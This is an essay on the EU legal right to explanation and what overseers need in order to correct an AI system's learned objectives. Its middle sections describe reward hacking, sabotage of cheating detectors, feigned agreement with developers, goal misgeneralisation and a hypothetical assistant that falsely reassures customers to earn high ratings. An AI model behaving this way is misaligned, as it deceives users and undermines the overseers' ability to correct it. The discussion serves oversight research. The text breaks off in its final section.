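# Explaining an AI System's Learned Objectives to Overseers: Lessons from the Legal Right to Explanation

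## Legal rights to an explanation and the objectives AI systems learn

The right to explanation in European Union law lets a person ask how an automated system reached a decision about them. It is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. For example, a lender that uses an algorithm to reject a loan application must explain to the applicant how the algorithm used their data. Lawyers argued for years over whether the right existed, until the EU's highest court confirmed that it did in February 2025. They now argue over what an explanation must contain and when one is required.

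Developers build many AI systems by rewarding good results in training instead of writing out rules, and a system trained this way may pursue something other than what its developers intended. An overseer is a person or body with the authority to change, restrict or stop the system, such as a developer's safety team, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court. Overseers cannot sensibly correct a system without some explanation of what it pursues. The judges and scholars who work on the GDPR have had to decide what an explanation of a machine's behaviour must contain before anyone can act on it. Overseers need an answer to the same question, although legislators did not write the GDPR for them.

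### Articles 13 to 15, Article 22 and Recital 71

Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose personal data an organisation processes, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process that data. Any duty to explain falls on the controller.

Article 22(1) gives data subjects the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the data subject, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the data subject's explicit consent. Article 22(3) requires a controller that relies on contract or consent to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the data subject to state a view, and a way to contest the decision, but it does not list an explanation among these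 safeguards.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 share a clause that requires the controller to disclose the existence of any automated decision-making covered by Article 22, along with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and envisaged consequences for the data subject. Article 13 applies to data that the controller collects from the person, Article 14 to data that it gets from elsewhere, and Article 15 to requests for access. Under Article 13 the information is due when the controller obtains the data, before it has decided anything, but a request under Article 15 can come years after the decision.

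Recital 71 includes, among its safeguards, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", but no article repeats those words. A recital is a numbered paragraph in a statute's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Recital 71 also says that the controller should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the factors that make personal data inaccurate, keep the risk of error low and prevent discriminatory effects.

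A second EU statute, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. It requires platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts (Article 17) and to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems (Article 27).

### The dispute over whether the right exists

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate in 2016 with a short paper, *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They read the new regulation as giving people a right to ask for an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least relate the model's inputs to its predictions, so that someone could find out whether belonging to a minority made the model less likely to recommend a loan. They were writing largely for computer scientists and presented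 the right more as a design problem than a legal one.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied to Goodman and Flaxman in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They argued that only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision, and recitals are not binding. The European Parliament's draft had put the explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in the preamble, which looks deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 apply before a decision has been made, when a controller can only describe how its system works in general. Because Article 15 repeats their wording, including the forward-looking "envisaged consequences", Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi gave it the same limited meaning. They concluded that the regulation provides only a "right to be informed". They thought people needed explanations, and wanted legislators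 to add the right they believed was missing.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the dispute over Recital 71 distracted from the word "meaningful" in the binding text. Information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who usually has no technical training. They therefore proposed a functional test, under which information is meaningful if it lets that person exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. A person who does not know the basis for a decision can hardly contest it. Selbst and Powles also thought a general account of a system could be more informative than their opponents supposed, because someone who knows how a deterministic model works and what data went into it can often work out why it gave a particular result.

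The two camps agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither based the right on Recital 71 alone, and both accepted that Articles 13 to 15 oblige controllers to disclose something. They disagreed about how to read "meaningful information". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi interpreted the phrase by where it appears in the text and when the text requires disclosure, while Selbst and Powles interpreted it by what the recipient needs to be able to do with the information.

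### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took six more years to reach the matter. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) pointed out that the SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The judgment concerned who makes an automated decision.

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. It groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as the group has. A lender received negative information from SCHUFA about a woman, called OQ in the judgment, and refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

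In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that division of labour. Article 22(1) applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A score can itself meet all three conditions where the third party "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a bank receiving a poor score refused the loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would hold the information without owing it to anyone, while the bank would owe an explanation it generally could not give. The duty to explain therefore falls on the organisation whose computation determines the outcome, even if another organisation formally issues the decision.

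A less noticed part of the judgment is closer to an overseer's concerns. The CJEU read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which binds controllers whether or not anyone invokes it. It also gave part of Recital 71 real force by requiring any national law that authorises automated decisions to oblige controllers to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. These duties concern how well the system works and do not depend on any one person's request.

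In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract at 10 euros a month with an Austrian customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that certain socio-demographic data about her carried equal weight, but the court found that this did not let her understand how the score was produced. The agency then supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it considered that the agency had already provided enough information.

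CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert concluded that the agency should give her the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data counted the same. The agency was also to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information. She had reason to be suspicious, because the information she had received showed her credit standing as very good.

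The Vienna court referred its questions to the CJEU, which answered them on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The CJEU reasoned that the main purpose of the information due under Article 15(1)(h) is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), and that someone who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it. It therefore found in Article 15(1)(h) "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it gave (paragraph 57). It defined the object of that right as "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain a specific result (paragraph 58).

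The Court also drew on different language versions of the regulation. Where the English has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese have a word closer to "useful", and the Romanian has "relevant". The German and English words can refer both to intelligibility and to value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them.

The CJEU also set limits that conflict with the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Drawing on guidelines that European data protection authorities had revised in February 2018, the Court said controllers should find simple ways to explain the rationale for a decision or the criteria used. Even when the process is complex, the data subject must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The Court added that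 it may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. A controller that claims trade secrecy must give the material to the authority or court, which then balances the competing rights and interests.

Selbst and Powles had the better argument on the central question. The right is in the binding text of Article 15, for roughly the reason they gave. Goodman and Flaxman were also right that it exists, but their argument was weaker. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had also warned that the conditions in Article 22 would keep any such right narrow, and that part of their analysis has held up well.

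### When the duty arises, and whether the law is changing

A ruling of 11 June 2026 by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, shows how narrow this right is. A man had asked a credit agency for information under Article 15. A mail-order company had looked up his credit score in April 2019. The lower court had found that a poor score could lead such a company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically, and it treated that possibility as enough. The agency objected that the law required an actual decision, not just that its score might have favoured one at some point.

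The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the agency and annulled the judgment. It held that the duty under Article 15(1)(h) applies only where there has been a concrete automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on the person asking. The lower court had not found that anyone had made such a decision about this man, so nobody could tell whether the score had determined it. The ruling binds only in Austria, and the Court of Justice could still take a wider view, but it follows quite naturally from the three conditions in SCHUFA. On this reading, a person who has been put at risk by a score but not yet turned down has no right to an explanation of the score's logic.

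Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that talks between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The amendment had still not become law by 17 November, when Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) referred to the changes as proposed.

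The text has changed between drafts. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council text that appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, describes Article 22 as a right of the data subject but clarifies in recital 38 that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That would make the contract exception easier to use and would probably lead to more fully automated decisions, though the safeguards of Article 22(3) would still apply to each one. The same draft would let controllers treat an access request as excessive if they can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. Since people obtain explanations through access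 requests, that change could matter as much in practice as any change to Article 22.

### How a system learns an objective that nobody specified

Credit scoring has a fairly settled purpose, and disputes about it concern the resulting score. But the purpose that many AI systems end up serving is uncertain because of how developers train them.

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, an algorithm adjusts the system over many rounds so that its behaviour earns a higher number on average. The specified objective is what the developers wrote down or rewarded. The learned objective is what the trained system pursues, as shown by its choices across situations. This definition is based on behaviour and does not assume that the system contains a goal in readable form.

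A system's behaviour can diverge from its developers' purpose because of the measure they choose. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants software to pick out good employees and must first define "good". If it chooses "rarely late", the software will favour people who live near the office and disadvantage poorer applicants with long journeys, even if they are better at the job. The software does what the company rewarded, so the fault lies in using punctuality as a proxy for being a good employee.

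The other way is harder to see because the reward may be faultless. Suppose two different objectives, U and V, rank the system's options identically in every situation it meets during training. Behaviour that scores well on U then also scores well on V, so no one can tell from the training record which objective the system has learned. The difference appears only in a new situation where U and V rank the options differently. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the system's skills carry over to the new situation but it uses them to pursue the wrong objective.

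Lauro Langosco and colleagues documented a clear case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent still jumped over the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had always led to the coin in training, and the agent had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. It made this mistake much less often when the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels.

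Language models give messier examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks would work (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model learned to cheat, for instance by ending a test program early so that the program reported success. Although it was rewarded only for passing tests, its behaviour also changed in settings that had little to do with passing tests. It sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating and sometimes feigned agreement with its developers' aims. The experiment shows that a learned objective can be much broader than the reward that produced it, but it does not measure how often this happens unprompted, because the researchers planted the knowledge of the tricks and chose the vulnerable tasks.

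An overseer also has to distinguish such cases from mistakes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. When the system does not know that harm will follow, they call it a mistake. For example, an AI agent might overload a power line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias the model has absorbed like an instinct, and they do not require deceit. The distinction affects the remedy, because better information might prevent the power-line agent's mistake but would not correct a system that pursues the wrong objective.

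### A customer-service assistant

A retailer might train a customer-service assistant on customer ratings. The retailer wants the assistant to solve customers' problems and states this goal in the written specification. Customers give one to five stars at the end of each conversation, and training makes the assistant more likely to give replies that earn higher ratings. This mostly works, because customers tend to be pleased when their problems are solved.

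But suppose a customer asks about a stuck refund. The assistant can start a tedious investigation, or it can reply warmly that the money is on its way. The customer will rate the conversation before finding out whether that was true. An assistant that has learned to solve problems will investigate, even if this lowers its rating by a star, while one that has learned to win high ratings will reassure the customer. The two would behave alike in thousands of easier conversations, and the ratings can't distinguish them because reassurance also earns five stars. An assistant might also reassure the customer innocently, because it relied on an out-of-date payment record.

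The specified objective in this example has two parts that can conflict, the written purpose and the starred reward. Something similar happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse whatever they proposed. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. User trials before the release had looked good, as one would expect if users were rewarding the flattery.

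Suppose the retailer's assistant refuses a refund with no employee involved. If the refusal affects the customer significantly enough, Article 15(1)(h) may entitle her to know which of her data the assistant used and how they led to the result. A true and sufficient answer might be that she bought the item 40 days ago and the limit is 30. She can contest that, perhaps because the delivery came late. The same answer is nearly useless to the retailer's safety team, who want to know what the assistant pursues across all its conversations, including those that satisfied everyone involved.

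The GDPR right protects individuals against decisions about them, and its drafters were not thinking about the goals of AI systems. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not oblige a developer to explain a learned objective to anyone. Article 58 lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks, but those tasks concern personal data. Applying the law of explanation to overseers is therefore an argument by analogy, and it is only as strong as the similarity between explaining a decision to the person it affects and explaining a learned objective to an overseer.

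The Court's method is the closest parallel. The judges asked what the data subject has to be able to do, and used the answer to decide what the explanation must contain. An explanation for overseers can be worked out from their needs in the same way. Other parts of the law fit badly. The explanation must be brief, which suits a phone customer, but a safety team may well want the formula. The Austrian condition also requires that somebody has already taken a decision with significant effects. Under that condition, the retailer's team could not ask what the assistant had learned until a customer had lost money.

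## Deciding what the explanation must let the overseer do

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what its recipient means to do with it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU worked out what the explanation of an automated decision must contain largely from the explanation's main purpose, which is to let a person contest the decision (paragraphs 55 and 56).

The judges also mentioned more basic uses of access to personal data. It lets someone check that the data are correct and that the controller is processing them lawfully, and then have them corrected or erased, object to their use, or claim compensation (paragraphs 53 and 54). Each use requires different information. Someone who wants a credit agency to correct a wrong birth date needs to see the date, but not how much weight the agency gives to age.

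American practice is similar. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) reviewed when society and US law demand reasons from human decision-makers. It found that the decision must affect someone else, there must be grounds to suspect an error, and someone must be able to act on the explanation. Nobody asks a roulette player to explain a winning bet, because the casino could do nothing with the answer. Explanations also take time. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors make fewer mistakes and can spend that time on patients.

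Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept distrust of the decision-maker, as well as suspicion of an error, as grounds for requiring an explanation. Company directors, for example, may be tempted to enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, so society may want boards to explain their decisions publicly and in advance, even if everything looks proper. Overseers of an AI system may need the same ground, because an assistant that has learned the wrong objective can still produce thousands of satisfactory conversations. The treatment of boards is therefore a better model for them than Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which, as Austria's highest administrative court reads it, requires no explanation until an automated decision has significantly affected the person asking.

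### Purposes that legal scholars have proposed

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed fitting an explanation to the action it is meant to support. They named three aims: to help a person understand a decision, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what they could change to get a better result next time. They argued that none of these aims requires an account of the system's internal logic.

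That is plausible for a loan applicant, because all three aims leave the lender's model as it is. The applicant might learn to earn more or borrow less, and the model would go on scoring people as before. An overseer, however, wants to change the system itself. The retailer in the earlier example wants to change the assistant so that it stops misleading customers, not to learn how customers should behave to avoid being misled.

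Lawyers expect more than this from the reasons that human officials give. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identified four functions of reason-giving in law:

- It improves the decision, because someone who must give reasons takes more care.
- It helps the person affected to challenge the decision, or to judge whether an appeal is worth bringing.
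- It respects both people as autonomous agents.
- It strengthens the decision-maker's authority, since people accept decisions more readily when reasons come with them.

They argued that automated explanations for the public serve only the last of these functions, authority. Having to write reasons makes a judge work more slowly and worry about what colleagues will think, but a prediction algorithm does not use the explanation generated for its output. Lay people can seldom follow the technical explanations well enough to challenge a decision, and it is doubtful that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy. The authority function worried them most, because a fluent explanation can win trust for a wrong decision. They cited research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification.

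This is a strong case against relying on explanations addressed to the public, but it does not apply to explanations for overseers. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider whether a duty to explain might influence the people who design and deploy a model, and suppose the effect is probably small. It could be much larger where an overseer can stop a release. Engineers who must explain the assistant's objective to such an overseer have a reason to choose a better reward than star ratings, much as a judge who must publish reasons has a reason to think harder. The paper also accepts that explanation techniques give experts clues that help them find the true cause of a problem. Unlike most customers, a safety team can follow up those clues.

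### How legal experts judged four explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) studied what lawyers think of explanations produced by software. They contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts played the in-house legal adviser of a bank that refuses credit to applicants its model predicts are high-risk. The explanations were meant for the bank's ordinary customers.

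Each expert saw a chart of how much each factor mattered across all the model's decisions, along with two of three types of explanation for a single refusal. The three types were a chart of how much each factor had contributed to the refusal, a table of altered applications that the model would have accepted, and a pair of if-then rules, one leading to refusal and one to approval. The experts judged each type twice, once for an applicant the model had rightly classed as high-risk and once for an applicant it had misjudged. Whether the model was right made little difference to their answers.

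The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. They thought the overall chart gave a customer nothing she could use to argue her own case. Six of them saw the table of altered applications. A small majority of the six thought it suitable for contesting a refusal, but the group considered it inadequate for checking that the decision was lawful and fair. One wrote that it "seems great to make a customer happy" but did not help assess the risk of discrimination.

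State and colleagues could not say that any of the four types of explanation complied with the GDPR. They concluded that the experts' view of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation let people exercise their rights, which is similar to the test the CJEU adopted. The nine experts were recruited through the researchers' professional network, and their views cannot settle what the law requires. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. They asked the experts to assume that the bank's explanations accurately reflected its model, which an overseer cannot take for granted.

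### Whether people can use what they are told

A person may receive a good explanation and still be unable to act on it. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) feared that the search for a right to explanation would encourage a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information instead of a remedy. They pointed out that disclosure is only the first step towards accountability, which also requires someone to justify their conduct, answer questions and face consequences.

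Edwards and Veale added that people who have suffered harm often want it undone more than they want it explained. In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, Mr Costeja González asked Google to remove a link to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long ago repaid. He won, and he apparently did not care why the search algorithm had put the page at the top of the results for his name. In a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale called for more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

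CK's case is the best reply on behalf of individuals. She could hardly argue with the refusal because the agency's own information, which showed her credit standing as very good, did not explain it. *Slave to the Algorithm?* itself concedes that an explanation may help to overturn a machine's refusal of credit, bail or welfare. The objection concerns people who lack time, expertise or power, so for overseers it supports sending explanations to bodies that have all three. Even then, a body with power may not use it, as CK found when the City of Vienna declined to enforce her ruling.

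An overseer could sometimes demand a result without an explanation, as Costeja González did. For example, the retailer could block the assistant from telling customers that their money is on its way. Removing one link was enough for Costeja González, but an assistant that pursues high ratings could find other soothing things to say, and the retailer cannot expect to remove that objective without knowing what it is.

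### Offering a justification instead

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that consumers need a justification more than a technical explanation. Explanation techniques arose to help developers improve their models, and consumers can do little with the weights and formulas they produce. Overall weights can even mislead, since a model might give income half the weight across all applicants and yet reject one mainly because of her credit history. Górski uses the term "regulatory fiction" for a company complying formally by handing over such figures without helping anyone.

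The alternative comes from a distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). We expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and connect them by argument, but not to describe the brain activity behind the ruling. Nor can the judge simply report that an expert witness decided the matter. In Górski's view, a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet the same standard.

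This suits the customer who wants a refund, since the 30-day limit is a justification she can contest. In two of State and colleagues' six interviews, the experts also wanted the bank to add a justification to its explanation. But a justification can be sound even when the system acted for another reason. Suppose the assistant refuses refunds to customers who rarely leave ratings, because disappointing them has little effect on its ratings. The retailer could look up the customer's purchase date and write a sound justification from the 30-day rule, and nobody would notice the real pattern. The CJEU ruled this out for data subjects by requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

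Górski places a judge's personal biases in the context of discovery. A system's learned objective belongs there too, and it is what an overseer is looking for. Górski does not really dispute this, since he limits his argument to dealings between businesses and consumers and accepts that developers and auditors need their own explanations. Overseers still need a justification before they can call a learned objective wrong, because somebody must first say what the system ought to pursue and why. The retailer has to supply that itself.

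### The four requirements of correction

To correct a system, an overseer has to identify its learned objective, predict what it will do in new situations, locate what to change, and verify that the change worked. An explanation is useful for correction to the extent that it helps with these tasks. The aims Wachter and colleagues proposed do not include locating or verifying a change, because a data subject cannot alter the model.

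To identify the objective, an explanation has to distinguish it from other objectives that fit the same record. "It tries to help customers" is not specific enough for the retailer's assistant, because an assistant that solves problems and one that seeks high ratings both look helpful in easy conversations. A better explanation would be that the assistant gives whichever reply is likely to earn the most stars, even when the payment record shows that the reply is false. If this is true, it identifies a case where the two objectives lead to different replies. The written specification cannot replace this explanation because it records only what the retailer wanted.

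The explanation should also make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Suppose the retailer tells the assistant that customers will now rate each conversation a week later, once they know whether the refund has arrived. If the assistant pursues high ratings and understands the change, it should start investigating stuck refunds, because false reassurance will now lower its ratings. If it has merely learned to soothe worried customers, it will probably carry on as before. Both accounts fit the old conversations but may call for different repairs, so the retailer needs an explanation that predicts which behaviour will follow. An accurate account of one refusal under the 30-day rule does not predict how the assistant will handle stuck refunds.

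Locating what to change means tracing the objective to something the overseer can alter, such as a reward, a set of training conversations, an instruction or a part of the model. The retailer might learn that customers give their star ratings before they know the outcome, and that several thousand training conversations earned five stars for a false promise. It could then delay the ratings or remove those conversations from the training data. A complete copy of the model's weights would be much less helpful by itself, because it contains every number the retailer could alter but doesn't show which ones matter. OpenAI came fairly close to meeting this requirement when it tentatively traced GPT-4o's flattery to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

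To verify the change, the overseer needs a test that would come out differently if the change had failed. The retailer could write new refund conversations in which the payment record shows that no money has gone out, and count how often the assistant promises it anyway, before and after retraining. Customer ratings are a poor test because they were high while the assistant was misleading people, and a successful correction might well lower them. The assistant's assurance that it now puts customers' problems first is not much better, because an assistant that still sought high ratings could say the same.

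How many of the four requirements an overseer needs to meet depends on its powers. If a regulator can only order a system off the market, identifying a harmful objective and predicting where it will do damage may be enough. A safety team that has to repair the system and put it back into service needs to meet all four.

### Why a formula or a full description is not enough

The CJEU's rule on intelligibility is harder to apply to overseers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that neither a bare formula nor a step-by-step description is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59), and that the controller need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm (paragraph 60).

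Paragraph 59 requires a controller that discloses the formula to still explain the decision in plain terms, and paragraph 60 allows it to leave the formula out. Neither paragraph stops a controller from supplying both the formula and a plain explanation. These rules are mostly good for someone like CK, who should not have to hire a statistician to find out why she could not have a phone contract. They also stop a controller from burying the reason for a decision in a hundred pages of accurate detail. But as the court-appointed expert in Vienna had seen, without the formula and some scores to compare, CK would find it hard to check whether a plain account was true.

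An overseer would lose more from a concise account. One honest sentence may be enough to identify an objective, and a page may support some useful predictions. But locating and verifying a change depend on details that a concise account leaves out, such as which conversations earned which rewards and how the assistant behaved in each test. The minimum in paragraph 61 is also wrong for this purpose, because it concerns which of a person's data went into a decision. "We used your purchase date and our returns policy" might satisfy it without revealing that the assistant seeks high ratings, since a learned objective is not part of anyone's personal data.

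The law does not require explanations for overseers to be this brief. The CJEU took the requirement to be concise from Article 12(1) of the GDPR, which governs what controllers tell data subjects. Article 58(1)(e), which entitles data protection authorities to all the information they need for their tasks, contains no such limit. The danger is that a developer will give regulators the same short explanation it gives customers.

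Two parts of the rule do suit overseers. First, information must be intelligible to the person who receives it. A safety team cannot read an objective directly from billions of weights, just as CK could not understand her refusal from a formula. Second, complexity does not excuse a failure to explain, though developers of large models may be especially tempted to use that excuse. Explanations for overseers need not be concise, however. An expert interviewed by State and colleagues suggested layered explanations for bank customers, with a short account first and more detail on request. Overseers could use the same arrangement if the detail includes the formula, the training records and the test results, and if they can trace each statement in the short account to the evidence for it.

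## Choosing between an account of the system and an account of one decision

The retailer could ask its engineers for one document describing how the customer-service assistant generally handles refund requests, and another explaining why it refused a particular customer. EU law requires both kinds of document from various companies. An overseer who wants to correct a system has to know which kind to ask for, or whether to ask for something else.

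### The system or the decision, before or after

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi set out the distinction in their 2017 paper on the GDPR. A system-level disclosure, which they called an explanation of system functionality, covers the system's logic, such as its decision tree or criteria, and the general consequences of using it. A decision-level disclosure covers the reasons and circumstances behind one result, such as how much each factor counted. They also separated explanations by timing. An explanation given before a decision can only describe the system, while one given afterwards can cover either level.

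Computer scientists call an account of the system "global" and an account of one decision "local". CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for a European regulation think tank, sorted EU law into these two categories and found that statutes and courts use different words for what they require: "reasons", "main parameters", "meaningful information about the logic involved". It also noted that the right local explanation depends heavily on the setting. Someone who has seconds to approve or block a payment needs a different explanation from a judge reviewing that decision a year later.

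The two levels can give opposite impressions of the same model. A partial dependence plot, a common system-level chart, shows how a model's average prediction changes as one factor changes. Suppose a late delivery makes the assistant more likely to refund customers who often leave ratings and less likely to refund those who don't, by the same amount. If the two groups are equally large, the average line is flat. The chart makes late delivery look irrelevant, although it affects every decision.

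A separate line for each customer would reveal the pattern, but a chart with thousands of lines is hard to read. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated both charts from 1 to 5 on several properties. The separate lines scored higher for capturing relevant factors (4 against 3) but lower for stability (3 against 4). These scores are expert judgements, not measurements, but they fit the example.

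### Two duties in the Digital Services Act

The DSA has a duty at each level. *The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes the statute as layered, with more duties for some services than others. Article 17 binds all hosting services, which store information at a user's request. Article 27 binds only online platforms, which also spread that information to the public, and it exempts micro and small enterprises.

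Article 27 requires an account of the system. A platform must set out in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender system, the software that selects and orders what each user sees. It must give at least the criteria that matter most in choosing what to suggest and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". Every user gets the same text and can read it before the system has recommended anything. Very large platforms must also pay independent auditors to check their compliance.

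Article 17 concerns single decisions. When a host removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts the host relied on, the law or contract term at issue, why the content violates it, any use of automated means, and the ways to appeal. It must be specific enough to let the user appeal effectively. Legislators thus used this method in 2022, before the CJEU applied it to the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

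Article 17 covers only restrictions and Article 27 covers only the general parameters, so neither entitles a user to know why a particular post appeared in her feed.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 statute on artificial intelligence, adds a second decision-level right. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives this right to anyone subject to a decision that a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) took on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, marking exams and allocating public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main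 elements of the decision.

CERRE had criticised the Commission's draft for requiring only system-level documents. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) write that the European Parliament added Article 86 late in the legislative process. They consider it deliberately wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it also applies when a human makes the decision but relies mainly on the system's output. They admit that the SCHUFA judgment had by then removed much of the need for it. The duty to explain the system's role is still useful, because a rejected loan applicant can find out how far the bank's employee relied on the credit score.

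Article 86 also revives a problem that the CJEU had solved in SCHUFA, because it places the duty to explain on the deployer, which may have bought the system and know little about it. Sovrano and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use, including guidance on interpreting the system's output. The deployer would have to explain one decision largely from a description of the system. These rules do not help the customer whose refund the retailer's assistant refused, because Annex III does not list refunds.

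Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general application date, but an amendment to the Act makes this less clear. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave that date. The amendment came from the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026 while the GDPR part was still under negotiation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment postponed the rules on classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended list of exceptions to the general date, which does not mention Article 86.

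Article 86 probably has little effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make an Annex III system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex also limits how the AI Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before that date. Their operators come under the Act only if the design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exempts the operator of every credit-scoring system in use today. An applicant whom a bank rejects this winter would do better to rely on Article 15 of the GDPR, as CK did.

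### What X published in 2023 and 2026

The social network X has published more about its recommender system than Article 27 of the DSA requires. It released code for its "For You" feed in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and again on 20 January 2026. No other major social network has done this.

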